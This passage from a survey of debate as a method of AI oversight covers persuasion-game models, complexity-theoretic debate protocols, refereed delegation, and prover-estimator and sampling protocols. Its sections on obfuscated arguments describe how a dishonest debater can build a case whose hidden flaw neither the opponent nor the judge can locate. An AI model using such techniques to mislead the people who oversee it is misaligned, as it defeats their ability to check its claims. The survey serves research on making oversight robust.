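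People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student had time to present evidence of improvement in one other city. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a second group of 62 chose Brussels. A reply from far away may suggest that the speaker had nothing closer, even though distance is irrelevant to the question. The samples were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

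Real debates probably don't use the best rule, because nobody could state it without reading out the whole table. In the later note, Glazer and Rubinstein work out what happens when the rule has to be stated in simple words. If the buyer can only ask the dealer for a bad report "next to" the seller's on the list, she makes five errors.

An arbitrary rule can also show which side has more evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually come with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. The politician has time to check only four examples from each side, and both sides can supply four. So the politician ranks all possible sets of four at random, announces the ranking and rules for whichever side presents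 the higher-ranked set. The stronger side has 35,960 sets to choose from and the weaker side has 70, so the weaker side wins only about once in 500 debates.

### Reading a few bits of a long debate

The referee in a public debate normally reads the whole transcript. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that the referee can read only a few bits of it. In their model, the two players write on a public tape as before, and the referee then tosses coins to choose which bits to read. A referee that tosses O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input's length, and O(1) means a fixed number, however long the input is.

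If the answer is "yes" and the yes-player plays well, the referee always decides correctly. If the answer is "no" and the no-player plays well, the referee errs with probability at most one-half, which it can reduce by repeating the check. Condon and colleagues compare the referee to a busy voter who hears a few randomly chosen sound bites and can tell who won.

The method first reduces the number of rounds the referee must read. In the game for quantified formulas, the players take turns choosing the values of variables. Each player now writes a fuller record in every round, including its replies to all its opponent's moves so far. The last two records should therefore contain a complete game, and the referee can substitute the values from that game into the formula.

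A losing player may try to stall by misreporting earlier moves, so that the last two records never agree on a complete game. The referee then picks an earlier round at random and checks that the records from around that time fit into the final ones and that the game was moving forward. A game with n variables must finish by the nth time it moves forward, so if there are far more rounds than variables, checking most rounds would expose the player who is stalling. With 100 variables and 20,000 rounds, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 1%.

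The next step is for the referee to read only a few bits of each record. A lie might affect a single bit, which the referee would almost certainly miss, so the players write their records in a code that spreads every difference widely. Part of the encoding uses a code that lists, for every subset of a message's bits, whether the subset contains an odd number of 1s. Under this code, the encodings of any two different messages differ in half of their places. For example, 101 and 100 differ only in their last bit, but their encodings differ in four places out of eight. The code makes long messages exponentially longer, so Condon and colleagues apply it only to short pieces of a more compact encoding. Finally, the yes-player writes a proof that the referee would have accepted the full records, which the referee can also check at a few random places.

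A referee may also need very little memory. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers a referee whose memory and number of coin tosses stay fixed however long the input is. This referee can decide every problem in P with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The prover reports what several pointers are reading at different places in the input, and the referee secretly follows one of them to check whether the reports are true.

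These methods suit a computer better than a person, because a person could not understand an encoded debate. They also have trouble with steps that depend on human judgment. The encoding relies on the PCP theorem, which gives every problem in NP a proof that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that this theorem, like IP = PSPACE, fails when a computation can consult a black box, such as a human judge. But with two competing debaters and some further assumptions, the verifier needs only a fixed number of human judgments to check any polynomial-time computation.

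A single prover can also keep the number of judgments low if the result would survive many wrong answers. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let the verifier return an AI system to a saved state before each question, so the system can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In an experiment, a program that identifies handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The verifier consulted it a median of about 76 times, although the largest computation contained about 67 million judgments. The protocol limited the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. For 76 random checks to be that reliable, each must have roughly a 30% chance of finding a false answer, so the computations must have been very robust to wrong answers.

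### One side computes and the other points

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the verifier must read if it uses no randomness. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the transcript, that a verifier must read to be sure of the right verdict. The debate can be any length, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

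Their main protocol, cross-examination, works like the debate about the caffeine review. It represents the question as a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two earlier bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Suppose Alice claims the circuit outputs 0 and Bob claims it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has given the final gate the value 1, he can point to that instead, because she has contradicted her own claim.
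3. The verifier reads which gate Bob chose, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. It rules for Bob if he has found an error or a contradiction, and otherwise for Alice.

If the output really is 0, Alice can write down the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If the output is 1, she must enter a false value somewhere to end with 0. The first false value in the computation depends only on true ones, so it can't follow from its inputs, and Bob can point to it.

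Bob needs log₂(size) bits to identify a gate, and the verifier reads three bits of Alice's argument to check it, so the total is log₂(size) + 3. For a circuit with a million gates, this is about 23 bits, with about 20 from Bob and three from Alice.

The same trick shortens other debates. After an ordinary debate on a PSPACE problem, Alice can write out every step of the calculation the verifier would have used to choose a winner, and Bob can point to a wrong step. The calculation has polynomial size, so the logarithm of that size is O(log n).

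Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the functions that need only O(log n) queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string. The advice may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. A verifier that reads *a* log n bits can follow at most nᵃ paths, so there are only polynomially many places it might look. The debaters can skip the rounds it would never read, and the advice can list where to look next after each sequence of answers.

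No protocol can do much better in general. Each bit the verifier reads can at most double the number of places it might look. If the answer may depend on any of the n input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, so it needs at least log n queries, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that around 20 queries are enough for an input of this size however complex the problem is, but the bound in their theorem can be larger. If choosing the winner of the original debate takes a circuit with n³ gates, the bound is about 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of such a debate.

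They also prove that coin tosses could lower the minimum of log n queries by at most about three. This is compatible with Condon and colleagues' result, in which the referee reads only a fixed number of bits, because their count covers only the debate and the referee can also read the whole input. Their referee uses O(log n) coin tosses to choose where to look, while in cross-examination Bob supplies a location about that many bits long.

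### Three unproved claims and one refutation

Cross-examination suggests a way to improve the debate about the car. Alice can state values without proving them, which makes them cheap talk, whereas the seller can't mention a report without showing it.

Suppose instead that the seller names three reports he claims are good, without showing any of them. The dealer wins only if he shows that one of the three is bad. If at least three reports are good, the seller can name three good ones, and the dealer has no bad one to show. If fewer than three are good, any three the seller names will include a bad one, which the dealer can show. The buyer is never wrong and looks at no more than one report. The judge in the damages case also relied on one unproved claim and one document to refute it.

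Glazer and Rubinstein describe this debate in their closing comments. They set it aside because they wanted to study how arguments relate to counterarguments. For that reason, they allowed debaters only to present evidence. The errors in their main model therefore don't follow from limited checking alone.

A debate can also be made error-free without unproved claims. In another debate that Glazer and Rubinstein give, nobody can lie, but the seller may concede that a report is bad. The five reports form a circle, in the order of the table. If the seller shows a good report, the dealer must show that one of the next two is bad. If the seller concedes a report, the dealer must show that the one before it or one of the two after it is bad. For example, when the battery, brakes and steering are good and the other two reports are bad, the seller wins by conceding the lights.

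Both remedies give the seller more ways to open. In the original debate he has only five openings, but there are ten possible sets of three good reports. He has ten openings if he can name any three reports, and also ten if he can open by either showing or conceding any one of the five.

| What the debaters may do | Reports the buyer sees | Errors in 32 states |
|---|---|---|
| The seller shows two good reports | 2 | 4 |
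| Both sides show one report at the same time | 2 | 5 |
| The seller shows one report and the dealer replies with one | 2 | 3 |
| The seller shows or concedes one report and the dealer replies with one | 2 | 0 |
| The seller names three reports and the dealer shows one | 1 | 0 |

The debate in which the seller names three reports also has a direct counterpart in complexity theory. Neither paper states this link, but it follows from the two models. "At least three reports are good" means that the first three are all good, or the first two and the fourth are all good, and so on through the ten possible sets of three. This is a formula of ten "and" statements joined by "or". The seller chooses one of the ten statements, the dealer chooses one report within it, and the buyer checks that report.

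Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of walk through a circuit to prove another bound on debate query complexity. The debaters take turns choosing which input of the current gate to follow until they reach a single bit of the original input, which the verifier checks. The number of queries is at most one more than the circuit's depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output. This requires fewer queries than cross-examination when the circuit is shallow, but a deep circuit can make the walk very long.

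The unproved claim is still useful when there is more evidence. Heckett and Conitzer's politician could ask one side to name 21 of the 40 wage increases as examples in its favor, and let the other side refute one. The politician would then need one check instead of eight and would never pick the wrong side. With thousands of examples, even reading the list would become a burden, because the judge would have to make sure it was long enough and contained no repeats. The first debater could add a running count, and the second could point to any line where the count was wrong, as Bob does with Alice's gates.

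Economists have also studied a judge who has no second debater and must choose what to check herself. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) consider a sender who makes claims about several facts and a receiver who can verify only one. They show that in many cases the receiver can learn everything by choosing at random which fact to verify. Whether this works depends on what the sender gains from the receiver's beliefs. In the debate about the car, a seller with two good reports could name them along with a bad one, and a single random check would expose him only one time in three, while the dealer would expose him every time.

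But the dealer has read all five reports, so he doesn't have to search for the bad one. In a larger case, the opponent may have to do the checking that the judge avoids. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a debater claims that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, the opponent may have to check all 50 to find one that doesn't.

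## What changes when the advocates must compute the truth?

Economists usually assume that an advocate, like the dealer with the five inspection reports, knows the state s when the game begins, and their models leave out what it took to find out. Complexity theorists get the same effect by giving the provers unlimited computing power. A real AI system has to work out the answer and then find what is wrong with its opponent's case, and the second task can be much harder.

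### Two servers and a weak client

Having to compute the truth does little harm when both advocates run the same program. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) designed a protocol for refereed delegation, in which a weak client gives the same job to several servers without needing to know which of them is honest.

Suppose two servers run a program of a million steps and report different results. They started from the same state, so their computations must have parted somewhere. The client finds the place by repeated halving, as in a public debate about a long computation. In the version that van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe in *VerSum*, it compares the two servers' states after step 500,000, and then after step 750,000 if they match or step 250,000 if they don't. Here is the search when one server makes an error at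 step 700,001:

| Round | Step compared | Do the states match? | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,001 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,501 to 750,000 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | | | 700,001 |

Each round halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so about 20 rounds are enough. The client then carries out one step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

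A state may fill gigabytes, so the servers send only a short digital fingerprint of each state. A server can later reveal the few entries that the disputed step uses and prove that they match the fingerprint. The fingerprints are secure only against servers with limited computing power. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol without this limitation, but that protocol covers only a class of highly parallel computations.

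The honest server does little extra work, because it has already passed through every state the client asks about. The client finds the error by comparing the two servers' records of the same computation, so the honest server never has to study the other's work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training neural networks. The referee finds the first training step on which the servers differ, then the first operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The method only works if honest servers' results match to the last bit, but servers with different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes their results slightly different. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that fixes the order, which adds about 60% overhead to running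 or training a small Llama model.

Provers can need far more time when they have to search for something than when they only follow instructions. In *Refereed Learning*, two provers help a learner choose the more accurate of two AI models. Suppose the models differ on only a handful of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Which model is better depends only on those inputs, and a prover that knows nothing about the models in advance has to find them. If the learner's choice must be nearly as good as the better model, however small the models' errors are, a protocol that works for all models needs provers that run for exponential time. This is probably true even if the provers can read the models' code, because faster provers could then be used to solve problems that most experts think take exponential time.

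### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a similar difficulty in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. A dishonest debater could often build what is now called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

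Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when in fact it is the product of two secret primes. Bob runs a fast test and learns that N isn't prime, though the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then argues as follows:

1. If N had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, which is about 10³⁰⁰.
2. There is no factor in the lower half of that range.
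3. There is no factor in the upper half.

Bob knows that one of the last two claims is false but not which. Each time he picks a half, Alice splits it again, and he would have to choose correctly about 1,000 times in a row to reach a single number that the judge can check. If he could do that reliably, he could factor N, and much of modern cryptography relies on factoring being infeasible. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in each range himself.

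Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that Alice's argument deserves no credit for going unrefuted. They also give a construction from formal logic without such an obvious clue. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false, and if A is false, it is the first, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false premise as true. Bob can't tell which claim is false without working out whether A is true.

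Alice can split each claim again. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. After 20 levels of splitting, there are about a million leaves, and if F is false, exactly one leaf is false. Both debaters may know that F is false, but all they can say about any given leaf is that it is almost certainly true.

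Alice looks for sub-claims that are probably true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that each one supports her answer, and repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. A reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told they hadn't done so systematically. It is therefore uncertain how often a fresh expert would miss the flaws.

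### Why a refutation has to be findable

The economists' refutability condition requires that, for every false claim, some advocate has evidence against it. In their models, an advocate who has a document also knows that she has it, so the defendant's lawyer in the damages case didn't need to search a million documents for the one that refuted her opponent. Bob does have to search for the false leaf. The judge could check it quickly if Bob pointed to it, but Bob doesn't know where it is.

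The refereed game is still sound in this case, because soundness requires only that some no-prover can win, and the no-prover that points to the false leaf does win. A prover with unlimited computing power could find that leaf, but the theorem doesn't help a judge whose debaters can't find it.

The judge also can't reject every argument that is long and hard to check, because honest ones can look the same. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano started to write out had about 30 steps before it was half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. A dishonest Bob could say that this argument must have a flaw somewhere but he can't find it, just as an honest Bob would say of an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks a random step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the obfuscated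 one.

Limiting the debaters to polynomial time greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Under the original theorem, the judge could decide every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano had extended this to NEXP by letting debaters question copies of each other that can't see the rest of the debate, much as a referee benefits from a yes-prover that forgets. With polynomial-time debaters, they conclude, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins and has a small chance of error. In practice, the argument must be short enough for a debater to write out in full. An elaborate debate may then be unnecessary, since an AI system trained to imitate a human checker could read the whole argument.

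Random checks still work if an argument is small, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. Li and colleagues say a later protocol avoids obfuscation when a problem splits into sub-problems in a sufficiently stable way.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a successful debate partly by how much computation it requires. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work than either debater. This turns the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie into a condition that a protocol can be proved to meet.

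The basic protocol is the one from the caffeine review, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one for the judge to check. Suppose the instructions take T steps. Bob can find an error for the same reason that the client could catch a dishonest server. He carries out the instructions himself and compares his results with Alice's. Each debater needs time proportional to T log T, where the logarithm accounts for the extra time spent keeping track of the place in memory. For a million steps, this is 20 million operations, up to a constant factor. The judge still needs at most one human answer, however large T is.

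Alice may also have to propose a solution, such as her own plan for reviewing the research on caffeine. She then writes down the plan and a justification, and the debate is about whether they pass a set of checks. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the plan, so it leaves out the work of finding one.

People don't always give the same answer, so in a fuller version Alice states the probability of each answer. A number K measures how sensitive the result is to these probabilities. If no probability changes by more than 1 percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than K percentage points. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but doesn't depend on T.

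The number of samples doesn't depend on T, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples of human judgment when K is 1. Better constants may be possible, but some questions also have a large K. For a contract that is fair only if all 1,000 of its clauses are fair, K can be about 1,000. K² is then about a million, so asking one person about every clause would take far fewer judgments. The single-question guarantee is much more attractive, but it requires people's answers to be predictable.

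The protocol also requires Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that very capable systems may do calculations that cannot be written out this way at a feasible length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. Justifying the rule to a person might take an argument as long as the training data.

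Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes a million steps, and each would take another million to explain to a person, so the full argument has a trillion steps. Alice could instead write only the first million, in her own shorthand. Bob would choose one, Alice would explain it in another million steps, and Bob would choose one of those for the judge. This takes only about two million steps in total, but it requires Bob to recognize a false step in the shorthand. If the most either debater can honestly say about each step is "I don't know", Alice can guess all the answers and get exactly one wrong. To be sure of finding the error, Bob may have to expand all million steps, which would take the full trillion.

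### When silence is ambiguous

The car buyer faced a related problem when sellers with a poor test result could stay silent and look like sellers who never had the battery tested. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, that would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a manager has such information only with probability q, and a manager without it can't prove they don't have it.

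Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to £100 million, and its manager knows the value with probability q. An informed manager discloses the value if it is above some threshold t, measured in units of £100 million. A manager whose firm is worth exactly t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the price of a silent firm must equal t. That price is an average over firms with uninformed managers, which are worth 1/2 on average, and firms whose informed managers are withholding values below t, which are worth t/2 on average. Setting the average equal to t gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t = 1 − q. As q rises, the threshold falls, and so does the price of a silent firm.

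A judge faces a similar ambiguity when Bob fails to refute Alice, though this is an analogy, not a published theorem. Let f be the chance that Bob finds a flaw if Alice's claim is false, and suppose he never finds one if it is true. If the judge starts out 50% confident in the claim and Bob finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 1/(2 − f).

| Chance that the manager is informed (q), or that Bob would find a flaw (f) | Price of a silent firm | Judge's confidence in a claim that Bob doesn't refute |
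|---|---|---|
| 0% | £50 million | 50% |
| 50% | £41 million | 67% |
| 90% | £24 million | 91% |
| 99% | £9 million | 99% |
| 100% | Nothing | 100% |

Both theories usually assume what the last row describes, that the advocate can always speak when there is something to say. The obfuscated argument with a million leaves belongs in the first row. Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false leaf, so the judge learns almost nothing when he fails to find it.

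The analogy does not extend to the motive for silence. Dye's manager may be hiding bad news, whereas Bob wants to win and would show a flaw in Alice's claim if he had found one. He may know that she is wrong without having found a flaw, but his saying so is cheap talk, because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a true claim.

Another difference, more dangerous for the judge, is that Alice influences f by choosing how to construct her argument, whereas q in Dye's model is fixed and known to investors. A judge who has seen Bob expose 90% of false claims might be 91% confident in a claim that Bob can't refute, even though Alice designed the argument so that he had no real chance of refuting it.

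Silence becomes more informative if the audience can find out whether the advocate had anything to say. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that managers disclose more as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has received information. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test with a similar purpose, but of what Alice knows instead of what Bob knows. In the factoring debate, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she wrongly says no, he can show the factor. If she admits she doesn't know, she probably didn't know in the original debate either.

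That inference works only if the two problems are equally hard, and the researchers say they can't yet express this condition in a useful form. Bob also can't always make a test problem with a known answer. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, making a puzzle together with its answer is as hard as solving one.

### What debaters can learn

Even if a good argument is short enough to write down, a debater may not learn to produce it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused on whether a judge can certify an answer and neglected whether training will teach a system to give it. They also doubt that AI's main advantage over people is raw computation. A system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve problems that are extremely hard in the worst case, and they think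 it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. If so, a debater is more like the car's seller than complexity theorists assume, because it knows facts that the judge doesn't.

In their model, debaters face a long series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, a Proposer gives an answer and exchanges arguments with a Responder, and then the judge rules. The debaters don't know which arguments will persuade this judge, and nobody tells them the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count the Proposer's wrong answers and put no limit on thinking time, so the difficulty is separate from obfuscation.

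In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer can open with either of two arguments. After the strong argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. After the weak one, she gives the Responder's answer. The Proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and discards any that loses. If the Responder always disagrees, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it settles on the right combination. But if the Responder always agrees, there is a one in four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument and never changes.

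A common training objective allows a Responder to agree with the Proposer even when the Proposer is wrong. Against a perfect Proposer, a Responder loses every round, so every strategy has the same worst-case record. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses the Responder could have avoided, which rules out agreeing with a wrong answer it could have defeated.

They also give an example in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, even with this better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The example has one easy question and endless others on which the Proposer must guess which argument will persuade the judge. The Proposer can expect to win at most half of those rounds, so guessing at random on the easy question doesn't worsen its worst-case record. The gap comes from this lenient worst-case standard, so the example is weak evidence that cooperation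 works better in general.

The results about mistaken judges are more worrying. Let d be the number of wrong answers that the best cooperating debaters may have to give before they learn what they need, if they don't choose at random. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each question except in k corrupted rounds, the number of wrong answers needn't be much more than k. In one example, cooperating debaters expect fewer than nine mistakes in total if the judge is always right, but if she is wrong in 2% of rounds, they expect to be wrong in at least 3%, however long they train.

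## Which arguments can debaters of limited computing power settle?

A debater who knows that an argument is wrong, but not where, may still be able to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong. Two recent protocols rely on this. In one, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, and in the other, he picks sub-claims at random for closer inspection. Neither protocol requires Bob to find the flaw, so both can handle some obfuscated arguments. But Alice has to use arguments that a few small errors wouldn't overturn.

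### Betting on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob starts by stating how likely Alice's answer is to be true, and Alice receives a small reward that rises with this probability. The debate then repeats these steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each sub-claim is true. His estimate for one may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
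3. Alice picks a sub-claim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. This becomes the current claim.

After each split, the judge works out what Bob's new estimates imply about the current claim and compares this with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains if the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round.

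Suppose three studies all support a finding, and Alice claims that at least two of them do. Bob gives her claim a 50% chance of being true, and Alice bets that this is too low. If Bob then gives each study a 90% chance of supporting the finding, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is 97%, and Alice wins her bet. He can avoid this by giving each study a 50% chance, which is consistent with his first estimate. But Alice then picks a study and bets that 50% is too low. The judge reads the study and agrees with her, so Bob loses this later bet, which has higher stakes.

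Now suppose Alice is wrong. Her claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so his estimates still imply that her claim is false. If Alice bets that one of the estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average.

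Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob always has a similar defense in principle. With somewhat more computation than Alice uses, he can produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with uninformative estimates and repeatedly corrects errors that Alice could exploit. It needs only a modest number of corrections, but each one uses the true answers, which Bob doesn't have. The proof therefore shows that an efficient strategy exists, but not how Bob could find it. The computation his strategy requires also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split, so Alice must split claims into only a few parts.

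The proof assumes that Bob can reason by the same methods as Alice, which would be true if they were copies of one model. A reader asked what would happen if only Alice knew where the flaw was, and Irving replied that a stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

### Arguments that survive small errors

A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten sub-claims are true. He would be completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice would have little to gain by exposing him in the next round. If she split a sub-claim into ten parts, he could be just 1 point off on each.

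To beat this tactic, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that doesn't depend too precisely on the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example in which someone who is 90% confident in each sub-claim should be, say, 95% confident in the main claim. Their main theorem requires that an error of a certain size in the estimates for the sub-claims cause an error less than half as large in the main claim.

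If five sub-claims each have an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that most are true is 99%, but the chance that all are true is only 59%. Majority voting therefore cuts the chance of error from 10% to 1%, while requiring every sub-claim to be true raises it to 41%.

If the argument is stable and Alice knows the answers to her own sub-claims, she can secure a minimum reward by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero. Honesty is therefore the outcome of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice (the leader) chooses a strategy and Bob (the follower) chooses his best response to it. Developers could approximate this in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still be wrong about a small fraction of them.

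Only the honest debater needs a stable argument. If Alice has none, lying still doesn't help her, but she may not be able to win by telling the truth either. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on the post that this leaves the original problem of distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones largely unsolved.

Attempts to train systems this way are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long passages of text. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed its behavior. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.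 But they also list small models and shallow trees among their experiment's limitations. Since larger models would probably split claims more sensibly, their result is weak evidence against the protocol.

### Measuring how easily errors overturn a claim

Li and colleagues replace the bets with random sampling. Their protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily errors among the sub-claims can overturn the main claim.

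Suppose Alice answers several yes-or-no sub-claims, and a fixed rule such as majority vote combines her answers. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse the result. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to this linear program:

- Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more.
- For each sub-claim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1.
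- ρ is the largest possible total of the weights.

The weights describe the best way to hide errors. Suppose Alice makes all the errors in a block together, and does so for each block B with probability w(B)/100. Each sub-claim then has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, but the main claim has a ρ% chance. If ρ is 4, the main claim is at least four times as likely to be wrong as any sub-claim.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same solution. Here, the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

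- Give each sub-claim i a weight t(i) of zero or more.
- In every sensitive block, the weights must add up to at least 1.
- ρ is the smallest possible total of the weights.

Bob uses these weights to choose which sub-claim to examine, picking sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ. The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim in that block, even if he doesn't know which block contains the errors.

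For example, Alice claims that most of 90 papers support a conclusion, and she marks 60 of them as supportive. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, because that would leave 45 supporting papers out of 90, which isn't a majority. If Bob gives each of the 60 papers a weight of 1/15 and the others zero, every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, so ρ is at most 60/15 = 4. The original program also gives 4, because spreading a total weight of 4 evenly over all the sets of 15 papers among the 60 puts a weight of exactly 1 on each paper.

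| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most papers support the claim, and 90 of 99 do | 41 | 2.2 |
| Most papers support the claim, and 60 of 90 do | 15 | 4 |
| Most papers support the claim, and 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 sub-claims must be true, and all are | 1 | 99 |

ρ also takes account of which sub-claims matter. Suppose a conclusion depends entirely on one key study, and 98 others are only background. A single error can overturn it, so checking a few of the 99 at random would probably miss the error. But ρ is 1, because Bob can put all his weight on the key study. The single-prover protocols for robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate* have a stricter condition, because the result must survive a small fraction of errors wherever they occur.

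### Catching a false claim at random

Before the debate, the parties agree on a limit for ρ and on the depth d of the argument tree. Each level of the debate then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't imply her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob solves the dual program. Alice loses if the result is above the limit.
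3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and it becomes the current claim.

After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is now the agreed limit. Suppose her answer to the current claim is false, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to all the sub-claims would imply the correct answer to the claim. Correcting the answers in B would reverse the result, so B is a sensitive block. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim that Alice has answered wrongly. The same reasoning applies at each level, so the chance that he stays on a false answer through all d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ, and the person then sees that Alice's last answer is wrong.

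With 99 sub-claims in every split and three levels, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If Alice must always have about a two-thirds majority, the limit can be 4, and a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. About 300 debates, each needing one human judgment, would catch it with 99% probability. If every sub-claim had to be true, the guaranteed probability of catching a false claim in one debate would be only 1 in 970,299. Reaching 99% would then take about 4.5 million debates, so checking every leaf would take fewer judgments.

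Doubly-efficient debate needs one human judgment for the same tree, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 leaves. In Li and colleagues' protocol, she answers only 297 sub-claims per debate.

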